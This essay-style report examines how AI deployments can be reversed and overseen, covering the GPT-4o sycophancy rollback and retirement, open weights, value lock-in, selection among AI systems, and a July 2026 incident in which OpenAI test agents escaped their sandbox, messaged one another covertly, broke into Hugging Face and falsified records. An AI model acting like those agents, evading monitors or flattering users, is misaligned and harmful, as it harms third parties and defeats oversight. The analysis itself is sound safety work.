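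A few of OpenAI's expert testers said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, a small group of users liked the update, and the launch checks didn't include a test for flattery. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and to try some updates with volunteers first.

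The rollback was easy because OpenAI ran the model on its own computers and still had the old version. It could not undo decisions that users had already made on the model's advice. Still, real use exposed a fault within days that the tests had missed. That supports learning from a reversible launch, although a trial with volunteers would have put far fewer people at risk.

A little over three months later, OpenAI tried to remove GPT-4o altogether. When it introduced GPT-5 on 7 August, it told VentureBeat that the new model would replace all the others so that users would not have to choose between them. Thousands of users protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o. The next day Altman said OpenAI would restore GPT-4o for some users, and by 13 August it was back in ChatGPT, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). Altman later said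 the company had "totally screwed up" the launch, as Roytburg reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (2025).

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work. One user called its loss without notice "a huge blow to business". About 27% expressed personal attachment, often describing the model as a friend or companion. Many users objected to having no choice, and Lai argues that this helped turn private grievances into a collective protest about users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate, so the study shows what kinds of dependence existed but not how common they were.

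The dispute continued after OpenAI restored the model. In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model during a sensitive conversation, regardless of which one the user had selected. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). It said that it had used the complaints to improve the personality of later models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share understates demand because only paying customers could choose the model, and even 0.1% of 500 million people would be half a million. Some users were building their own imitations before the deadline, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

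Removing GPT-4o in August was technically about as simple as the April rollback. It was much harder on users because it took away a model that had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days, while the rollback restored a familiar model after only a few days without it. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied 61,846 posts from the longer campaign and concluded that a technically newer version does not necessarily replace an older one for the people who use it. Everyone in the sample had used the protest's hashtag, so it includes few satisfied users.

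OpenAI said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. If that reliance was a fault, it was harder to correct because the people most affected had the strongest reason to resist losing GPT-4o. Nobody has measured how much of the attachment came from flattery, though, and many users valued the model for ordinary reasons such as its creative writing.

More notice would have helped. Wu cites research on programming interfaces that recommends providers mark a component as outdated, warn users and suggest a replacement before removing it. OpenAI did little of this in August, but gave about two weeks' notice in February.

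Reversal can also become impossible for outsiders. OpenAI kept some versions of GPT-4o available to programmers, but four days after the retirement it withdrew the one that tracked the model used in ChatGPT. According to Wu, the most recent fixed version available dates from November 2024. Researchers therefore cannot re-examine the later versions without OpenAI's help.

### Weights and actions that nobody can recall

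OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o because it had never published the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take them down, but it could not retrieve the copies. A developer that publishes weights deliberately can't retrieve them either. It can release a safer version later, but the old one stays in circulation, along with any versions whose safeguards other people have removed.

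Publishing a model's weights also protects users from losing access to it. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, people who depended on the model could have kept running it, and researchers could still study it. But a developer also can't withdraw a bad model once its weights are public, so the case for publishing is much stronger for a model whose worst uses are tolerable than for one that could help somebody make a weapon.

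Open models trail the best closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. In September 2026 the leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 on an index of ability run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Xiaomi said its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, then the leading open model, scored about 46. A gap in scores doesn't translate directly into months, but the research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open models were about three months behind on average.

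This lag has a quasi-option value because, while a new ability exists only in closed models, people can discover its dangers and developers can still restrict it. But three months is not long for that. OpenAI took almost that long to give notice of the Medicare intrusion. The lag also gives less protection if developers of open models don't act on what others have learned, or if somebody steals a closed model's weights.

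Agents can also do things that are hard to reverse, because they act on systems their developers do not control. Switching off an agent does not unsend an email or recover a leaked password. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, and that one of the models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported.

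Gardhouse and colleagues argue that occasional inspections give regulators no suitable way to intervene in what agents do. Whoever runs the agent is better placed to intervene, and can concentrate on the steps that can't be undone. For example, if an agent takes 200 actions to complete a task, and each has a 0.1% chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 18%. If only ten of the actions are irreversible, the chance of an irreversible mistake is about 1%, and a person who checks those ten and catches 80% of errors reduces it to about 0.2%. Approving ten actions instead of 200 should also reduce approval fatigue. Backups and a short delay before messages go out can make more of the actions reversible.

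It is hard to know in advance which ten actions to check. Deleting a database looks dangerous but is easy to undo with a good backup. Nobody can make a file's contents secret again once an agent has passed them on, even though reading the file looked harmless. An agent that finds an unexpected route into another organisation's system may also take steps that its operator never thought to classify.

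### Could advanced AI make decisions permanent?

Even the most entrenched political arrangements have always eventually ended, because rulers die, their successors want different things, and officials reinterpret orders. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do, could remove these sources of change. They think AGI would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years or longer.

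In their argument, the institution would record its values in digital form, perhaps as AI systems that understand and hold them, then store many copies and regularly compare them. With three copies, each having a 1% chance of corruption between checks, the chance that most are corrupted is about 0.03%, and with five it falls to about 0.001%. Since AI systems don't age, the institution would never need a new generation of officials who might disagree with the old one. If it was unsure how to apply its values to a new situation, it could consult an unaltered original.

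The institution would also need enough power to defeat outside challenges. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could last if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They claim that such lock-in is feasible but do not predict that anyone will choose it.

The calculation about copies assumes independent errors, so common-cause failures can undermine it, as they can other safeguards. Copying protects a set of values from random damage, but every copy would share a mistake in the original, such as an instruction that made no sense in circumstances its writers had not imagined. Such a mistake might eventually bring the institution down, or lead it to pursue something its founders never wanted, with nobody able to correct it. The argument also assumes that developers can make AI systems reliably loyal to a chosen set of values,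 which they cannot yet do.

No evidence can settle a claim about millions of years, but the danger could be serious without lasting that long. A government with automated security forces could keep a bad policy in place for generations. The hospital example suggests that a decision of this kind warrants a very long wait, because the possible loss is enormous and may be irreversible. This is a reason not to give AI systems final authority over force or over the rules for changing the rules. It applies much less to ordinary uses of AI that a later government could stop.

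### When the precaution is hard to undo

Delay and regulation can be hard to reverse too. A hospital group that waits a year to adopt a useful technology never recovers that year's benefits, and a treatment approved late cannot help patients who have already died. The OECD notes that a government cannot recover money it has spent on cutting emissions, but may also be unable to reverse the warming that occurs while it waits for better evidence. The effects of a pause in AI development could also be hard to reverse if a less careful rival used the time to gain a lasting lead.

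Rules can also stay in force after the reasons for them no longer apply. In 1973 the US aviation regulator banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. The rule limited speed rather than noise, so a manufacturer that designed a quieter supersonic aircraft still could not fly it over the country. The ban stayed in place until President Trump ordered its repeal in June 2025. It had also discouraged companies from building such aircraft, which limited the evidence that might have shown the ban was too strict.

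One way to keep a law reversible is to include a sunset clause, which makes it lapse on a set date unless legislators renew it. Its supporters then have to make their case again. The 1994 US ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons" lapsed this way after ten years. But expiry dates do not guarantee a serious review. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

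The length of a temporary rule also has to suit the pace of the technology. The moratorium on state AI laws that the US Senate rejected in 2025 would have lasted ten years, which is longer than the time since the first GPT model appeared in 2018. An overseer would learn far more from a one-year rule followed by a review of what the rule had prevented and what harm it had caused.

A sunset clause ends a rule unless legislators renew it, which is right only if a lapse would do little lasting harm. If a limit on chatbots expires because legislators are busy, they can restore it the following month. But if a ban on publishing the weights of very dangerous models lapsed for a month, a developer could publish some, and renewing the ban would not undo the release. For that kind of rule, it would be safer to require a review and keep the rule in force until legislators decide.

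Expiry dates can apply to permissions as well as restrictions. The European Union can approve a medicine before the evidence is complete, but the approval lasts only a year at a time and the manufacturer has to keep supplying data. A similar licence for a powerful AI model would let people use it early but require the developer to show each year why it should stay in use. This would work only for models that the developer still controlled, and the annual decision would become harder as more people depended on the model.

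## Selecting among systems already in use

An annual licence would make an overseer decide each year which systems should stay in use. Drug agencies and aviation regulators already do something similar. They let many variants into use, watch how each performs, and influence which ones continue and which ones people copy. This approach requires someone to notice which variants do worse and act before they spread, but it doesn't require anyone to predict faults before release.

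Biologists call this process selection. In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for it: the members of a population differ, they pass on their traits, and some traits lead to more offspring than others. None of the conditions requires genes, so they can also apply to companies, languages or software.

### How far AI models meet Lewontin's conditions

AI models vary. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examines 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing them. People made many of these by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, so a new model starts with its parent's weights.

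Laufer and colleagues found that related models resembled each other more than unrelated ones, but that two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more alike than a parent and its child. If the changes were small and random, the opposite would be true, because siblings are two steps apart and a parent and child only one. They conclude that developers change models quickly and in similar directions, for example towards supporting only English. Because they compared the models' labels and documentation, their results cannot show whether dangerous behaviour passes from parent to child.

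Inheritance is also messier in AI than in animals. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, point out that AI companies borrow ideas from one another, which mixes the lines of descent, and that engineers can replace an entire design. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes selection among existing variants from passing on improvements that a system has learned and from letting agents themselves direct the search for improvements.

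The third condition holds too, because some models attract users and descendants while others fall out of use. It is less obvious what counts as a member of the population. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) treats each AI instance, roughly one running copy, as an individual, and all instances that share an inherited policy as a lineage. A developer can end a whole lineage with one decision, more easily than any animal breeder can.

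### How much an overseer has to remove

Suppose that a faulty variant spreads faster than sound ones, perhaps because it is cheaper to run. Let *s* be its advantage in each period and *r* the fraction of faulty copies that the overseer removes. The ratio of faulty to sound copies is then multiplied each period by

(1 + *s*)(1 − *r*)

The fault declines only if this is below 1, which means that

*r* > *s* / (1 + *s*)

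If the faulty variant spreads 10% faster than the sound one, the overseer must remove more than 9.1% of faulty copies each period to lower the ratio of faulty to sound copies. An overseer who inspects half of all copies and catches 15% of the faulty ones among them removes only 7.5%, so the ratio grows by about 1.75% a period. With monthly periods, it would take more than three years to double, slowly enough that the overseer might think the problem was under control.

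The overseer could reverse the trend by inspecting 61% of copies, or by catching a little over 18% of the faults in those it inspects. It could also reduce the fault's advantage, *s*. If a fine or a change in liability cut *s* from 10% to 8%, removing 7.5% of faulty copies each period would be just enough. Mistaken removals make the task harder. If the overseer also withdraws 2% of sound copies each period, it has to remove 10.9% of the faulty ones to stop their share from growing.

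### Drugs, aircraft and cars

Drug agencies have poor information for choosing which drugs already in use to investigate. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, and analysts look for pairs of drugs and side effects that are reported unusually often. If 2% of the reports about a blood-pressure tablet mention liver damage, compared with 0.5% of the reports about other drugs, the ratio is 4. Under a common screening rule, a ratio of at least 2, with three or more cases, is worth investigating. Analysts can calculate the ratio without knowing how many people take the tablet, but publicity about a side effect can also raise it.

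Most side effects are never reported to the agency. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% went unreported, or 85% in studies of specific serious reactions. At 85%, the tablet that injured 400 people a year would lead to about 60 reports.

When an agency does find a fault, it seldom removes the drug. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third later received a serious new warning or were withdrawn, but manufacturers withdrew only three. The median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years.

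Aviation regulators have more control over the aircraft already in service. An airworthiness directive is a legal order that requires owners to inspect or repair every aircraft of an affected type, if necessary before it flies again. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the American regulator grounded about 171 aircraft with the same panel, and on 24 January it approved the inspections that would let them return to service. The regulator could reach every affected aircraft because each one has a registration, a known operator and maintenance records.

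Car recalls are much less complete. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that owners brought in about 65% of recalled vehicles for repair on average. Manufacturers lose track of cars as people resell them, and American owners can generally ignore a recall notice.

Software updates can close most of that gap, but they don't guarantee that the repair works. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to strengthen the checks that drivers using its Autopilot system were paying attention, a change it could send to the cars remotely. Four months later, after further crashes in updated cars, the American road-safety regulator began investigating whether the fix was adequate.

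### Many copies, few models

A developer that hosts its own model can do better than any carmaker because one update changes every copy. OpenAI returned all ChatGPT users to the earlier GPT-4o in about a day. For hosted models, *r* can reach 100% once the developer knows about a fault and is willing to act.

There are few leading models to choose among, however. If four companies supply most of the market, withdrawing one model disrupts perhaps a quarter of all users, who would move to models that often make the same mistakes. Four models are also too few to show why one causes more incidents than the others, since it may differ from them in its training data, its safeguards and the kinds of customer it attracts. A developer could make a more useful comparison by randomly assigning users to two versions of its model, but it would then be doing the selecting itself, by its own criterion.

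Open models have the reverse problem, with too many variants for anyone to update them all. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that over 60% of models on Hugging Face lacked information about their parentage. Suppose someone finds a dangerous fault in a base model with 1,000 descendants. If 60% of them are unlabelled and half of the others are repaired, only 200 are fixed. The paper proposes reconstructing family trees from the models' weights, which would help an overseer find the 600 unlabelled models, though the overseer would still need some way to make their owners act.

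### What the market rewards, and what comes with it

Even without an overseer, customers and companies select among AI systems. Whether this corrects faults or spreads them depends on what they select for. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, using populations of 20 agents that did arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one that had a reworded copy of a highly profitable agent's instructions.

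In one market, agents earned 100 units for any answer and paid a large fine for wrong ones. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In another, there was no fine for wrong answers, but agents paid one unit for each token, or fragment of a word, they wrote. A typical agent at the start used 309 tokens per problem, so it lost about 209 units a round and would run out of money in five rounds, having started with 1,000 units. Agents that answered without writing out their working survived. By the end, average token use had fallen to 160 and accuracy to 10%.

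Accuracy collapsed in the second market because this model gets the sums right only when it writes out its working. Selecting for short answers therefore also selected for wrong ones, though nobody wanted them. The agents had no memory and never learned the rules, so they could not have been scheming. Accuracy drifted upwards when the researchers replaced agents at random, so the rewording of instructions cannot explain the fall.

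Selection also removed most of the variety among agents in the token market. In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. An overseer who then wanted accurate agents would have had few promising ones left to copy. Pilgrim and colleagues designed the experiment to link the two traits, and used only one model and one kind of task, so it shows that the mechanism can occur but not how common it is.

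El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a similar effect within training. They had two small open models, Llama and Qwen, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another model played an audience of 20 people and chose between pairs of messages, and El and Zou trained each writing model on the winners. The results below are from a version of the training in which the writing models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the same model before this training, minus 50 percentage points.

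| Task and model | Gain (percentage points) | Harm measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The harms generally rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The abstract's figures for sales and elections pair a gain from one model or training method with a harm from another, so the rows above are a fairer comparison. On social media, Qwen's disinformation almost tripled, adding about 31 false posts per 1,000, while Llama became more truthful as it won more often. The rise in misrepresentation was about three pitches per 1,000, and in two of the three scoring runs the rate was the same before and after training.

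When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar traits instead of by life stories, populist rhetoric and misrepresentation still increased on average. Disinformation in elections did not increase, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons. But real customers can return a product that doesn't match its description, and the simulation left out that penalty.

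### Why the faults that survive are hard to find

An overseer who selects systems for good behaviour rather than sales still depends on a test of that behaviour. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulates many generations of models facing such tests. Each model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has a test score and a true value to the world. A belief is deceptive if it scores well but does harm, whether or not anything intends to deceive. Models with higher scores are more likely to be copied into the next generation.

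If scores are unrelated to true value, a quarter of beliefs are deceptive at the start. Repeated testing raised the average share of deceptive beliefs to about 35%, because the test removed low-scoring beliefs, including useful ones, and kept high-scoring ones. With a perfect test, the share fell to zero. Selecting harder on an imperfect test made the population settle sooner but hardly changed the final share.

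In a more complicated version, 10% of beliefs came from a deceptive group, and about 32% were deceptive at the end. The actual increase was smaller than these figures suggest, because some beliefs from the neutral group also counted as deceptive from the start. Still, a deceptive belief can become *fixed*, meaning every surviving model holds it. Selection then cannot remove it unless new variants appear.

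Eicher also tried several remedies. Changing the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the models' average true value. Making the test a better guide to true value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but also lowered the models' scores. Combining these two changes and letting new beliefs enter each generation reduced deception by 8.7 points without a significant loss in scores. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary. The simulation contains no real AI systems, and its percentages cannot be used to make forecasts about them.

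When an overseer catches obvious faults more often than subtle ones, subtle faults make up a growing share of those that remain. In a hypothetical group of 100 faulty systems, 90 have obvious faults and 10 have subtle ones. Each round, the overseer removes half of the obvious cases but only 5% of the subtle ones. After five rounds, about three obvious cases and eight subtle ones remain. The overseer has eliminated nearly nine-tenths of the faults, but 73% of those left are subtle, up from 10% at the start. The overseer would therefore catch only 17% of the remaining faults in the next round, compared with 46% in the first.

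A falling number of detections can therefore mean that the systems are getting safer, that the remaining faults are harder to see, or both. If the subtle faults also spread 10% faster than sound systems, removing 5% of them a round is below the 9.1% threshold, so they will increase even as the overseer records fewer detections. Thorough checks on a small random sample, including systems nobody suspects, would help reveal this. These checks cost more per system and help only if they can find faults that the routine test misses.

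### Does selection favour selfish AI?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety uses these ideas to argue that competition among companies and armed forces will weaken their control over which AI systems spread. Because natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour, he argues, the most influential systems will probably be selfish, meaning that they will expand their own influence at people's expense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a shorter account by Hendrycks and colleagues, uses "selfish" even for systems that help people build more intelligent but less understandable successors.

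Hendrycks imagines two companies, one whose agent must never break the law and one whose agent must only avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options, so it will do better whenever breaking the law helps and nobody notices. Other companies then copy it to keep up. On this view, a few careful developers cannot solve the problem, because less careful ones will outcompete them. AI generations can be very short, so large changes could happen within years or less.

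Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, yet breeders have made many of them gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from breeding. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and they consider AI domesticated because people still decide which models to develop, release and retire. In their view, domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since some people breed fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

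Boudry and Friederich also dispute that competition erodes safety. Aviation became much safer while airlines competed, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash, and nuclear power has one of the lowest death rates of any energy source. But many victims of an AI system, unlike the passengers killed in a plane crash, may never have been its customers. They acknowledge that such progress depends on consumer demand, regulation and liability, so their reply supports good oversight more than it gives reason to expect safety without it.

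One objection to the comparison with dogs is that an intelligent system might work out what its breeders want and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that this argument is circular, because such a system would have to be selfish already. Their reply is fair for claims about motives, but it doesn't cover cases like the arithmetic agents, where a harmful trait spread without any motive, because the market did not penalise it.

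*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models a market in which firms own machines whose software divides their output between goods for people and new machines that run the same software. An efficient machine makes just enough new machines to replace itself, while a self-promoting one makes more and leaves less for people. If buyers can see exactly what software each machine runs, they pay less for self-promoting machines, which then die out.

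If buyers can judge machines only from imperfect signs of performance, prices cannot hold back machines that are just slightly self-promoting. Making a deviation smaller reduces its advantage, but reduces the market's ability to recognise and penalise it much faster. In terms of the removal threshold, suppose that the fraction removed is ten times the square of the advantage:

| Advantage | Fraction removed | Fraction that must be removed | Result |
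|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9.1% | Declines |
| 5% | 2.5% | 4.8% | Spreads |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | Spreads |

Small deviations can then accumulate as each becomes the new normal. If the signs are even slightly imperfect, the only stable outcome in the model is one in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

That conclusion is extreme because the model assumes that machines reproduce their own software and that only market prices hold them back. A regulator could inspect machines directly, or require every new one to run an approved version instead of its parent's software. The model gives little indication of how long the decline would take, and if the deviations were very small, it could be slow enough for people to notice and respond. The model does expose a weakness in the comparison with domestication, since breeders can select only for traits they can observe.

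Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves and competing for computing power without human supervision, selection could well make them selfish and resistant to being switched off. Both sides therefore have reason to want people to keep control over which systems can be copied, by whom, and with what changes. The dispute continued in 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where Boudry argued that evolvable AI is "not yet" a Darwinian threat.

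### Failures that leave nothing to select

People learn from selection by seeing some variants fail, so it works only if society can recover from the failures. An aircraft crash is a tragedy, but regulators can learn from it how to protect the rest of the fleet. If an AI system caused a catastrophe from which society could not recover, nobody would be able to choose a better variant afterwards.

Selection needs variety, but when a single system could cause a disaster, every extra variant adds another chance of one, as with the 100 countries that might each let someone build a catastrophic weapon. A good record also provides limited reassurance. To be 95% confident that the yearly risk per system is below one in 1,000, an overseer would need about 3,000 system-years without a disaster, and the systems would have to stay much the same throughout.

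Overseers can instead use warning signs to decide which systems stay in use. Aviation regulators act on near misses, and a developer could withdraw an agent that tried to bypass its restrictions, even if it did no damage. This protects against a catastrophe only if smaller, visible failures come first. A system that behaved well until it was able to resist correction would give no such warning.

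## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 tested against the criteria

OpenAI's agents showed several warning signs before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had left some safeguards off so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a closed environment, but many communicated with one another, reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems.

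In the METR and Redwood Research report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main unauthorised channel and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI used only for internal research. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offered to the public.

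The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and two OpenAI statements about training, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
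| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI stops the tests and connects them to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
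| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the experimental model and its close relatives |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks; its largest planned run remains on hold |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI's own staff noticed the problem first, about six and a half weeks before the break-in. The alert of 27 June still left two weeks to act. Responders traced it to the test and saw that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised against stopping the test. OpenAI gives no reason in its account of that day. The staff may have taken the activity for part of the exercise, since a test of hacking ability is meant to produce suspicious activity.

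On 5 July OpenAI took the service offline, closed the route the agents had used and rebuilt the service, but it did not find out why so many agents were looking for a weakness. Testing resumed on 7 July, and within about a day the agents had found another way onto the internet. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the agents' message board or why it mattered, although other staff had seen signs of it in May and June. As with the 737 MAX, different groups had different parts of the information.

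Hugging Face was faster. Its security team cut off access on Monday afternoon, about 58 hours after the agents first extracted secrets from its systems early on Saturday 11 July, according to the times in OpenAI's report and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Software that uses AI to sort security signals had flagged the attack. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover had been a weakness.

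The day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data had been affected. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July a security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents gained much deeper access to OpenAI's systems.

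OpenAI then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so, and the two companies realised, nine days after the break-in began, that they were investigating the same attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI partly agrees. It wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have" done so.

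According to the same post, OpenAI's current monitoring, which covers models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This monitoring was not running on the tests in July. The claim is plausible, but it is weakened by the fact that OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitor for the review. A monitor adjusted to recognise one attack may do worse on the next. Staff had also already received more than a day's warning, so better detection alone might not have changed the outcome.

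A change to the default response looks more useful. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. In June, by contrast, the test continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come more than two hours before the next major intrusion in OpenAI's timeline.

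### Who investigated, and what they could see

OpenAI led the investigation into its own conduct. It hired the security company CrowdStrike, which assisted its lawyers and checked its main findings. It also invited METR and Redwood, whose three investigators spent six days at its offices. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI chose the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its planned remedies. They could therefore report much more about the agents than about the people supervising them.

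More time on site gave the investigators much better evidence. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the end they had spoken in some depth with nine researchers and had about 1,300 records. They checked these against the agents' messages and found that the records covered most of the relevant activity.

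There was still far too much material for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse it. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive. They saw no evidence that it did this on purpose, but could not rule it out. The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the records, apparently as small experiments. A reviewer from another model family would have reduced one obvious conflict of interest, although models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

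OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also say that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, though they stand by their findings. This shows that evaluators can feel pressure even when they aren't paid.

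A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes, required by law if companies refused. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself wants outside investigations to go further and examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether a developer's remedies would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower investigation could establish the basic facts sooner.

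### Who stopped the work, and who restarted it

OpenAI made every decision to stop or resume its own tests and training. Hugging Face could block the agents from its systems but could not switch them off, and the agents went on to attack OpenAI's infrastructure for another six days. The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August, after the tests had ended.

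Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it blocked the test altogether and paused its most capable models in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume, which is less wasteful than one halt for everything and lets a company restart the safest work first.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It gave two reasons, the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks, so it is unclear how long OpenAI would have paused for the incident alone.

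OpenAI says it restarted the large run after setting new safety and security requirements. METR and Redwood had released their report two days earlier without examining the remedies, so they could not confirm that the remedies worked. On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, an agent again got past its internet restrictions despite the new measures, though these may have helped OpenAI end that run sooner.

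### What Hugging Face could do for itself

Hugging Face could not have avoided the attack by ending its relationship with OpenAI, its customer, because the agents used other people's credentials. Those people had not agreed to take part in the test either.

Being able to leave commercial providers did help Hugging Face with the investigation. It first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender studying an attack from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers. AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually have taken days, without sending any stolen credentials outside its systems. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before they need it, but doesn't regard the episode as an argument against safeguards on commercial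 models.

Hugging Face's separate investigation was also valuable to others. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its reconstruction of about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face matched logs that an agent had left behind with logs from its own platform, so the result did not depend on what OpenAI chose to disclose. When the companies compared notes on 20 July, Hugging Face recognised one of OpenAI's internal addresses and an outside account the agents had used. Either company alone would probably have taken longer to identify the source.

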